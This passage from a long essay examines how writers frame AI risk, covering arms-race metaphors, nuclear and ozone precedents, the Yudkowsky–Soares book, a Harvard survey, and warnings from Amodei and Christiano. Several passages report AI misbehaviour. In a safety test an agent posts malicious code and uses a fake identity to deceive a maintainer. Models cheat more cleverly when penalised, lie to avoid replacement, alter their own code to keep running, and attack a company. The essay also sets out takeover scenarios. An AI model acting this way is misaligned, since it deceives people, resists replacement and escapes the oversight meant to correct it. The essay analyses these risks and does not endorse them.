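The whole argument also assumes that each government would hold back if it trusted the other to. If racing alone pays well enough, as it could for AI developers under a shared limit, a government will race whatever anyone calls the contest. Language can matter where racing alone is too risky to pay well. With the same invented scores as for the developers, a government gets 6 if both sides hold back, 3 if both race, 1 if it alone holds back and 4 if it alone races. Its choice then depends on *p*, its estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back:

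- Holding back scores 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 5*p* on average.
- Racing scores 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p* on average.

Holding back is better when *p* is above 0.5. Speeches that lowered the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 would therefore start a race, even though nobody's interests had changed.

Racing alone might score so poorly for several reasons, such as lost trade, but the most obvious is that the technology could destroy whoever builds it. Harding does not expect AI to do that, so her argument about language is strongest if AI is more dangerous than she believes.

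### Where the anthology's authors differ

The contributors agree that "arms race" is a bad description, but they want different things in its place. Harding thinks that competition between nations is inevitable but objects to treating it as a fight that one side must win. Anne Bouverot and Martin Tisné, special envoys for the Paris AI summit, reject the idea of a race altogether and want policy to focus on practical results for the public. Martha Lane Fox, a technology entrepreneur and member of the House of Lords, prefers the constructive precedent of aviation, where companies treat safety as part of the job. Roy Austin of Howard University's law school worries about civil rights and wants excluded communities to help design AI.

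Taro Kono, a former Japanese foreign minister, instead uses Japan's experience to warn that middle powers lose influence if they become complacent about new technology. A reader in Tokyo or London could easily take this warning as a reason to compete harder.

In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), Cambridge economist Diane Coyle explains that the arms race metaphor has lasted because the leading AI companies are fighting each other for market share, and people project that fight onto the countries where the companies are based. Coyle prefers to compare AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology that makes whole economies richer. That comparison is fair as far as economic growth goes, but it is little help in understanding the risks that make people think of the bomb. Coyle calls the idea of superintelligence arriving next year "fanciful",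 and someone who expected it soon would find the comparison much less reassuring.

The historian Lawrence Freedman argues that domestic pressures can lock states into competition as much as real international necessity does. This is the hardest point for Harding to answer, because if Freedman is right, a government that stopped using the phrase "arms race" would still face the same pressure from companies, generals and voters.

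Other critics have proposed milder terms, such as "geopolitical innovation race", which Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) suggest in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens"*. This term is more accurate, since most AI is not a weapon, but an official who fears losing an arms race will probably fear losing an innovation race too. Harding prefers the Space Race as a comparison and urges policymakers to use it in her essay.

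### Do words or interests drive the race?

Researchers can easily show that politicians talk about a race and avoid regulating AI. Showing that the talk causes the policy would require varying the language while keeping the interests the same, or the reverse.

| Possible test | Result if language matters most | Result if interests matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Officials play the same crisis game, but only half the briefings mention a race | Those who read about a race cooperate less | Both groups behave alike |
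| A leader drops race language but keeps the same chip controls and spending | The rival relaxes | The rival carries on |
| Racing would cost powerful companies money | The government races anyway | The government protects the companies |

US chip policy comes close to the last of these tests, and it supports the explanation based on interests. The Trump administration talks constantly about beating China, yet it has repeatedly loosened export controls on advanced chips, including by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to allow such sales if it believed its own rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues take the loosened controls as a sign that the government has not consistently been racing.

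Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom Luisa Rodriguez interviewed, prefers the term "adoption competition" to "arms race" and notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defence department's budget. That figure may leave out most of the race, because private companies are doing the spending. Ferguson cites forecasts that they will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years.

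Harding told Khalili that the framing also came, more cynically, from opponents of regulation, who found China a useful bogeyman. But others were sincerely concerned about China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes journalists who found that, whatever the Biden administration said in public, its senior officials brought up China in every background conversation.

People can sincerely believe they are in a race when they are not. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany, which never came close to building a bomb, but the bomb the project produced gave the Soviet Union a real reason to race. That history supports Harding's view that a mistaken belief can start a real contest. It also suggests that the bomb itself did more than talk of a race to bring the Soviet Union in.

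### Harding's own worst case

When Khalili asked in the WIRED interview where the present path leads, Harding said its natural conclusion was excessive government control over AI and less safe systems, because countries would not have found ways to work together on problems such as security and disease. She said smaller countries would become "vassal states" that had to pick a superpower. The headline called this a disaster, and the article presented her as seeing evidence that a worst-case scenario was already taking shape.

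The best-known advocate of constructive precedents therefore uses worst cases too. She rejects those about machines but uses ones about politics, which she would say are better supported because concentrated power has many precedents and human extinction has none. Still, she structures her warning like the ones she criticises, describing a terrible outcome, claiming that we are heading towards it and asking readers to change course.

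As a remedy, she proposes a coalition of middle powers, perhaps Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK, that would pool their strengths and bargain with both superpowers. This is more definite than the four principles in her book, but it is addressed to governments and leaves ordinary readers with little to do.

### Niall Ferguson's case for the comparison

Ferguson embraces the comparison that Harding rejects, but proposes a policy she could largely support. He thinks AI could obviously become a weapon of mass destruction, as nuclear fission did. AI could help a criminal or a hostile government design a biological weapon or attack a country's payment systems.

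Ferguson's main evidence is Mythos, a model that Anthropic developed and initially shared with selected organisations. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that would have let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system used to protect important networks. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. Ferguson draws on an argument that such tools favour attackers in the short run, because a defender has to find and repair every flaw while an attacker needs only one.

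He then compares the present to the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. China knows that its rival has a weapon it lacks, and it cannot count on American restraint. It might therefore act first by taking control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China could do this without invading, by starting to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring the United States to stop it.

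Ferguson takes his remedy from the later Cold War. In the 1950s the United States relied on threatening all-out nuclear war, a threat so extreme that it was hard to believe. It then moved towards a doctrine of flexible response, which gave it options short of all-out war, and after the Cuban missile crisis it negotiated limits on nuclear tests, on the spread of nuclear weapons and eventually on their numbers. Ferguson wants the United States and China to reach a similar understanding now. They would use their joint dominance of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, and AI companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more powerful models to the public.

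Ferguson uses the bomb to measure the danger of AI and as a model for arms control, but rejects it as a reason to race. He thinks American boasting about AI frightens China, which is close to Harding's point. But Harding believes that treating AI as a lethal weapon prevents cooperation, whereas Ferguson believes that rivals negotiate because they fear the weapon. The Outer Space Treaty is an example in his favor, since its makers had nuclear war constantly in mind.

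His argument is weakest on timing. He acknowledges that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but argues that China needs to talk now because it is behind and vulnerable. The Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable when it refused the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear work. Hatz cites researchers who conclude that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. China might welcome limits on American AI, but an agreement that kept China in second place would look much like the plan Stalin rejected.

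NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that agreements with China would do little to reduce the rivalry and would probably hurt the United States more. It cites trade deals, saying China has taken the benefits and used its power to avoid the obligations. This objection applies to Harding's diplomacy as much as to Ferguson's. It is weaker if compliance can be inspected, since a country does not need to trust a rival it can check.

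Compliance is harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that people can copy technical knowledge and trained models indefinitely, while a bomb needs scarce materials. It adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees, so there is no obvious place to draw the line. Röhrlich's history weakens the second objection, because the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology was never clear either. Governments had to negotiate that line, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreements about where it lay.

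They may have less time to do so with AI. The IAEA opened 12 years after Hiroshima, while Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

### What followed Hiroshima

People who want strong rules for AI often tell a short version of this history, in which the world saw what the bomb could do, became frightened and brought it under control. Hatz found several writers who draw a pessimistic conclusion from it. They contrast today's disagreement about AI with a "unified response" to Hiroshima, as if AI governance could not advance until something equally terrible happened.

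Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, calls the idea that the shock of the atomic bomb persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons "too simple". Several leading figures of the time thought they could not prevent the spread. When President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953, he wanted to share civilian nuclear technology and discourage new weapons programmes. But he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable, draw attention away from its military uses and shape the new world order. Governments eventually adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

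In *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a summary of a journal article about the atomic bomb, Matthew Rendall writes that leading scientists and many politicians called for international control, or even world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognised the danger, governments had built their defences around nuclear weapons and found them very hard to give up.

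The shock of the bomb led officials to seriously discuss, for a few years after 1945, handing it to an international body, an idea that would have sounded absurd before the war. Hatz reports researchers' view that a new technology can briefly make such ambitious proposals possible, even if most of them fail. A writer who uses the bomb to show the scale of the danger from AI can reasonably hope to start a similar discussion, but has little historical basis for promising that controls will follow.

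Fear of the bomb did not keep the public focused on it. Rendall describes surveys, from the Cold War and more recently, in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. It seemed far off compared with unemployment or inflation, and they did not think they could do anything about it.

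## "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and the case for stating the worst

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wanted to make the danger from AI harder to ignore than the danger of nuclear war, so they put the worst case in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It came out in September 2025 and became a New York Times bestseller. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a research group that wants an international halt to developing the most advanced AI, and Soares is its president.

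### From a statement to a forecast

The book quotes a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) notes that hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

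The sentence could attract so many signatories because it left out nearly everything they disagreed about. It contained no probability, date or policy, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 90%.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much more definite. They think that superintelligence, if companies build it on the current path, will very probably kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they deny that they are warning about a remote possibility "just to be on the safe side". But the book's title is conditional, which is easy to miss, and it leaves open whether anybody will build superintelligence.

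### The argument in steps

Bateman and Soares (2025), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a podcast interview from the Carnegie Endowment, go through the book's reasoning:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that exceeds people at every mental task, and they will probably succeed. Soares thought it could happen that year or take ten years, but probably not twenty.
2. Nobody designs the result in detail. Engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers inside a model but not what the finished numbers do, much as a breeder can manage animals without understanding their DNA. The system can therefore end up with drives that nobody intended.
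3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so a superintelligence with the wrong goal would compete with people for them. Soares compares this to ants losing their nest to a skyscraper, though the builders have nothing against ants.
4. People would lose. Soares says that planning a defence would be like someone in 1800 planning to fight a modern army.
5. Nobody would get a second try, because a failure at that level would leave people unable to make one.

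The authors conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until people understand it far better, which would require the major governments to agree.

All five steps must hold for the title to be true. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, objects that the book leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give AI the intended aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. That is a fair objection to the authors' confidence, but it weakens the case for their concern less. A reader who gave each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance that the whole argument is right at about 59%, which is well short of certainty but still terrible.

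There is more evidence for the second step now than when the book came out. In a 2026 safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a software project, then used a fake identity to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was acceptable (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Anthropic did not intend to build a system that would do this. The incident is much weaker evidence for the fourth step, since people discovered it and the institute reported no harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute replayed the scenario. They also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

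### The argument for candour

Soares argued for bluntness in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a 2025 essay that also asked readers to pre-order the book. He thinks listeners are good at noticing embarrassment and tend to treat the danger of extinction as a shameful thing to believe in if the speaker does. In his view, speakers have a better chance of being taken seriously if they treat extinction as an obvious and serious threat.

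Soares's best evidence is a story about a dinner where guests softened their warnings about AI for an elected official who already believed the stronger version. He encouraged the other guests to say what they really thought, and the boldest remark was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they had a much bigger fear, that AI would improve itself until it wiped everyone out, and thought this could start in as little as three years.

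Soares also thinks that softening the message leads to weaker policies. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that he says more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. One of the drafters, a friend of Soares, concluded that a slightly milder bill might have become law.

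Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that politicians who opposed AI regulation, such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, objected that it would help China win or protect established companies from competition. He concluded that they had never understood such rules as an attempt to prevent extinction. He thought the bill was partly to blame, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual reports. Listeners notice that mismatch and suspect that the speaker is hiding something.

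Soares admits that the bill could have been vetoed because it was too alarming or because it was not alarming enough. His friend later pointed out that even if plain speaking worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

The endorsements for the book are slightly better evidence. MIRI's essay reports that the authors approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. But most people working in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. Officials may be more willing to hear warnings about extinction than to be seen agreeing with them. That would limit candour as a political strategy, because officials have to vote in public.

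The blog Astral Codex Ten describes a wider disagreement about tactics. Some campaigners think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI is betting that the public is tired of carefully tested phrases and might turn against AI if somebody made the case clearly.

The argument for candour does not depend entirely on that bet, because writers also have a moral reason to say what they believe. But this reason supports worst-case framing only for writers who expect the worst. Harding thinks a frightening article about extinction would be untrue, so by Soares's rule she is right not to write one. The rule counts against a writer who privately fears extinction but writes about IVF because it is easier to get published or invited back.

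Soares also distinguishes what a person says from how they say it, and accepts that an arrogant manner can cause a backlash. The book seems to have avoided that reaction from at least one outsider. Huntington (2026), a doctor who reviewed it for a family medicine journal, called its tone "not shrill".

### When the first failure is final

The deepest objection to constructive precedents is that they come from situations where people could recover from their mistakes. Yudkowsky used past failures as precedents to develop this argument in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

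In November 1982, NASA engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years. They wanted to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive instructions, so the engineers lost the means they had provided for correcting mistakes. Yudkowsky thinks plans for correcting a superintelligence after its release could fail in the same way.

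In 1993, NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidiser vapours most likely leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers knew the relevant physics very well and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but they could not reproduce the whole journey on Earth. Similarly, tests on an AI too weak to take over may not reveal what a stronger one would do.

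His last example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they calculated that German troops would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give the French time to bring up reinforcements. In 1940 the Germans crossed faster than expected and France fell. Its commanders had relied on lessons from the First World War that no longer applied.

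These cases show that testing, experience or a plan for repairs does not make a single attempt safe. But Yudkowsky chose them for their outcome, just as Harding chose hers, so they can't be used to estimate how often single attempts fail. Some single attempts succeed. Viking 1 had already survived its one attempt at landing, and Germany took France by surprise with only one real chance to do so.

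A precedent can mislead when there is no second try. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to control a technology has a 30% chance of working. A society that can try five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who looked only at how such histories ended would conclude that control usually works, but a society with one attempt would still have a 30% chance.

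But Yudkowsky's argument applies mainly to building superintelligence, and much less to the politics of limiting it. Talks on weapons in space failed for six years before the superpowers agreed on anything, and nobody died as a result. Governments could likewise fail several times to agree on a limit for superintelligence and then succeed, provided nobody had built it in the meantime. How many tries they get depends on how fast AI advances. Precedents for reaching an agreement therefore remain fairly relevant despite his argument, unlike precedents for repairing damage afterwards, such as a regulator closing a careless fertility clinic.

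More hopeful researchers reply that people can learn a great deal from weaker AI before the decisive moment. Soares accepts this, so the disagreement is about how many of those lessons will still hold for a superintelligence. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report a discouraging result from current systems. When developers penalise models for cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead, which developers could easily mistake for success.

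### How the book uses hope

Despite its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves a good deal of room for hope. If the catastrophe needs somebody to build superintelligence, people can prevent it by not building it. The book's last chapter is called "Where There's Life, There's Hope". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas, shares the book's view that AI developers are being reckless but is less optimistic about stopping them.

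Yudkowsky and Soares give readers a goal as well as a warning. On the book's website, they describe themselves as fans of most technology and write that humanity should build superintelligence one day, after learning much more. Their immediate advice is to "back off, and find some saner approach."

The authors also use constructive precedents. Their website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and they describe the treaty's mechanisms as "grounded in historical precedent". *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed treaty, cites the agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, the bans on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The speaker says these precedents show that governments have done somewhat similar things before, but warns the audience not to conclude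 that such a treaty would be normal or sure to work.

That is almost the same as the best defence of Harding's examples. People who expect extinction therefore need constructive precedents as much as she does, but they introduce them after the reader has understood the danger.

In Witte's terms, a treaty gives readers some reason to think a response could work but little reason to think they can take part, since only governments can sign one. In his essay, Soares asked supporters to order the book early so that it would reach the bestseller lists and attract national attention. An ordinary person can at least do that, though it is a small step compared with the danger.

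### The Harvard survey

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about the book for about 13 minutes. He then had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer who raised counterarguments, and took audience questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and could match both sets of answers for 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

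Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
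|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| All matched attendees | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The rise in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% or 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so the median could only move in jumps. It rose 20 points while the average rose by about six. Most people (61%) did not change their answer. The increase from 93% to 96% amounts to about two people, although the share who agreed strongly rose more, from 73% to 85%.

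Newcomers to the subject changed their minds most, which is encouraging for writers who want to reach people who have never thought about it. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers. The decline among experts comes from two people out of ten, so it may be due to chance.

The respondents had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with this title. Even before the talk, their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who in 2023 answered a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded. In a national poll that year, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement about global priority, but only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in 2024. The survey therefore cannot show how a sceptical or indifferent reader would react, or why extinction messages rank low in tests on broader audiences.

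The study also had no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt a high answer was expected, or because an hour's discussion of any AI danger would have had the same effect. Others may have left before the second survey because they were unconvinced. A better test would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or a speaker using constructive precedents, then check months later what they believed and whether they had acted on it. Soares was the speaker and also co-wrote the study, which is another reason for an independent test.

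### Fatalism

Readers who are convinced that everyone will die may give up. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the most prominent critic to make this point. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". People who think a catastrophe is certain have no reason to work for limits on AI, which makes those limits less likely.

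Yudkowsky and Soares do not think doom is inevitable, since they propose a way to avoid it, but a reader could believe in their remedy and still think governments will never adopt it. The wider evidence on fear appeals is mildly reassuring, because Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which such appeals backfired. At Harvard, support for making the risk a priority rose along with estimates of the danger, but it is easy to agree that governments should make something a priority and then do nothing about it. The fatalism objection remains plausible, though there is no good evidence that this book has made readers fatalistic.

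### Amodei on "doomerism"

Amodei uses "doomerism" to mean both fatalism about AI risk and thinking about it in a "quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", used language that sounded like religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme measures without enough evidence. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable and turned AI risk into a partisan issue. As a result, he says, politicians in 2026 cared more about AI's opportunities, even though the danger had come much closer.

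He presents this partly as his impression and offers no evidence that alarming language caused the change. A new American administration, competition with China and the money invested in AI could each explain much of it. SB 1047, which Soares thought far too mild, also failed.

Amodei's own essay is also frightening. He writes that a competent official might call powerful AI the most serious national security threat in a century, "possibly ever", and describes several ways it might exterminate humanity. He says he wants to "jolt people awake". Despite his complaint about science fiction, he opens with a scene from the film *Contact* and names his section on AI escaping control after a line from *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

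The disagreement is mainly about probability and policy. Amodei thinks the risks can be overcome and that "our odds are good". He argues that people who think AI will inevitably seek power have mistaken a theoretical argument for proof. In his account, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. He still considers dangerous behaviour a real possibility, so he wants limited rules now and stronger ones if evidence of imminent danger appears.

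That is a sensible way to regulate a technology if the evidence arrives before the catastrophe, but someone who believes the first failure will be final cannot count on having it in time. Amodei also has a commercial interest in rules that let his company continue, although this does not make his argument wrong.

Some of the evidence Amodei was waiting for soon arrived. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, he published another essay, which called for slower development and warned that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. The essay brought Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, somewhat closer to the people he had criticised in January.

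### "Hoax"

An extreme claim is easy to mock. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's second essay, President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to an Associated Press story in Business Standard, *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump was replying to calls for more government oversight from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, so his response is weaker evidence against worst-case framing than it looks. He dismissed their warnings despite their moderate reputations and multibillion-dollar AI companies. He also compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he calls a hoax despite the extensive evidence for it. A politician who dislikes regulation can dismiss almost any warning that might lead to it, however carefully worded.

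Trump also softened his dismissal somewhat. By early November, he was saying he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

### Christiano's warning and the problem of dates

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He called this his most important sentence and put it at the start of the first of three lectures. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as helpless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die, but unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he did not predict that everyone would.

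Christiano is hard to dismiss as one of Amodei's "least sensible voices". He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He is also known for caution, so his decision to open with the worst case carried more weight than it would have coming from a habitual alarmist.

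Christiano explained that no model or set of comparable past events can supply a probability, so any figure is a personal judgement (Christiano and Wiblin). He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hoped the actual chance would be much lower, because he expected people to take more care. This is a useful answer to fatalism because it states the danger plainly and makes clear that the probability depends on what people do.

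"High risk" is vaguer. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) notes that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He had since become more worried, partly because of AI's achievements in mathematics in October. A 15% chance of losing control of the world is high compared with the risks people accept in aviation or medicine, but many listeners would take "high" to mean more likely than not and feel misled if they later learned the number.

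A warning with a date can also damage the speaker's credibility if the date passes and nothing happens. Logically, the damage should be modest. Suppose one person had put the chance of a takeover within three years at 15% and another at 1%. If no takeover happened, the first would have given that outcome an 85% chance and the second 99%, which is little reason to prefer the second person's judgement. Even if the first person had said 50%, the evidence would favour the second by only about two to one. But journalists and voters rarely reason like this, so a writer who opens with a three-year warning should expect people to remember the date without the odds.

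Leaving out the date creates the opposite problem, a prediction that is hard to refute. Soares says the timing is very hard to predict, so a few years without disaster would not prove him wrong, and critics can complain that nothing would. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make that complaint in the title of their essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are hardly neutral, since they work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say it will help destroy the world, but it is reasonable to ask for predictions that can be tested. A writer can partly meet that demand by naming smaller things that should happen first, such as AI agents deceiving people more often in tests, and by admitting it if they do not happen.

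Press coverage can omit the qualifications from even a carefully qualified warning. Field's article for Forbes Australia reported Christiano's three-year warning and the story about the fake identity. It did not mention the coin flip, his hope that the real chance was much lower, or his third lecture, in which he proposed transparency, shared safety standards, international coordination and a slowdown.

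## Tristan Harris's 2025 TED talk and the ozone treaty

Unlike Christiano, Tristan Harris put his warning, precedents and remedies into a single talk, which he gave at the TED conference in Vancouver on 9 April 2025. Harris is a former design ethicist at Google and co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that campaigns on the social effects of technology. In his talk, the worst-case framing comes before the constructive precedents.

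### The order of the talk

*The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), the edited text of the talk, begins with the failure to prevent harm from social media, which Harris had warned a TED audience about eight years earlier. He says people at the time talked about what the technology made possible, such as giving everyone a voice, and neglected what was probable when companies profited from attention, such as outrage and compulsive use. According to Harris, the public first doubted the harm and later decided it had been inevitable, although different design choices could have prevented it.

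He overstates how settled this is, since researchers still disagree about how much social media has contributed to young people's distress. His warning also came late. By 2017 Facebook had about two billion users, so the business model he criticised was already very hard to change.

Harris then applies the same distinction to AI. New medicines and materials are possible, but he thinks two bad outcomes are probable. If everybody gets powerful AI without restrictions, he expects chaos, with more fraud and hacking, and more help for people who want to make biological weapons. If a few companies or governments keep it to themselves, he expects a dystopia of concentrated wealth and constant surveillance. The "narrow path" of his title lies between these outcomes, with power matched by responsibility at every level.

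Both outcomes depend on people's ability to control AI, which he goes on to question. He cites tests in which AI models lied to avoid replacement, cheated at games they expected to lose and tried to change their own code so they could run longer. Meanwhile, companies were cutting corners on safety to reach artificial general intelligence first. He calls the situation "insane" and asks the audience who feels comfortable with it and who does not.

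That question lets people in the room see that others share their alarm. Harris argues that each developer carries on because it believes someone else would otherwise build the same thing, and that developers could coordinate if everyone knew that everyone considered the path insane. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma can still want to win the race even if it agrees that the race is insane.

Harris then draws his most useful distinction, between believing that something is *inevitable* and believing that it is *difficult*. People who think the present course is inevitable stop looking for alternatives, and so help to make it happen, while people who think changing course is difficult still have a reason to try. Harris asks whether the laws of physics would push AI onto this path if nobody wanted it. The distinction does not depend on this example, which is too easy because plenty of people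 do want AI to take this path, and those who call the race inevitable usually mean that money and rivalry will drive it.

Harris offers three precedents for doing something that once looked impossible: the nuclear test ban treaty, restraint on editing genes that children would inherit, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He immediately concedes that "AI is much harder to solve than these examples", but adds that people have hardly tried.

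Harris's remedies are mild compared with the danger. He suggests restricting manipulative AI companions for children, making developers liable for defective products, protecting whistleblowers and campaigning against surveillance. None of these would stop a company from building a system it could not control. Soares made a similar complaint about the California bill, saying that people who really feared extinction would ask for more. Harris also asks ordinary listeners to talk others out of fatalism, which anyone can do, though it is hard to tell whether it works.

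Harris spends only two sentences on the ozone layer. He claims that people acted just before they would have permanently lost the ability to do so, which makes the ozone case sound more like AI than it was. There was no known point after which action would have been useless, although every year of delay would have added to the damage.

### From a prediction to a treaty

Manufacturers used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to propel sprays, cool refrigerators and clean electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, predicted that CFCs would drift to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone without being used up, so one atom could destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

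The predicted ozone loss was small and distant, about 5% over 100 years according to Susan Solomon, an atmospheric scientist whom Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin interviewed for the Your Undivided Attention episode *The Crisis That United Humanity*. Few people took notice for six months. The two chemists then called for a boycott of spray cans, of which Americans had bought 2.9 billion in 1973. Solomon remembers a "get on the stick" campaign that urged people to switch to stick deodorants, and says spray can sales plummeted.

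In 1978 the US government banned CFCs in most sprays, and Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar rules. The larger European countries did much less. CFCs also remained legal in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and demand for those uses kept growing.

CFC manufacturers fought back by hiring lobbyists, paying for rival research and telling Congress that a ban would cost hundreds of thousands of jobs, according to Third Bit's *Lessons from Ozone*, a blog post that draws on two histories of the subject. In 1975 Du Pont, one of the largest producers, said it would stop making CFCs only if scientists worldwide agreed on the danger and regulators acted. The company presumably did not expect either to happen soon.

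Diplomats moved slowly too. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) dates the first UN plan of action to 1977 and the start of negotiations to 1981. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not promise any cuts.

Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring. Its scientists had at first suspected their instruments. NASA then found the same losses in its satellite records, where software had marked the readings as probable errors. Solomon, who went to Antarctica to investigate the cause, says scientists had expected a slow, worldwide decline and instead found about half the ozone missing in one region.

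Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. On the podcast, Harris says that 198 countries came together in the 1980s. The treaty has 198 parties now, but Solomon corrects him, recalling that there were about 25 at the start. Solomon also remembers the original terms as only a freeze on production, but developed countries agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs and then halve it by 1998.

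Poorer countries got a grace period during which they could increase their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. China and India still objected that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and now wanted others to give up cheap refrigeration. In 1990 governments responded by setting up a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. Third Bit reports that the fund had paid out more than $4 billion by 2023, and that China became one of the main recipients and complied consistently.

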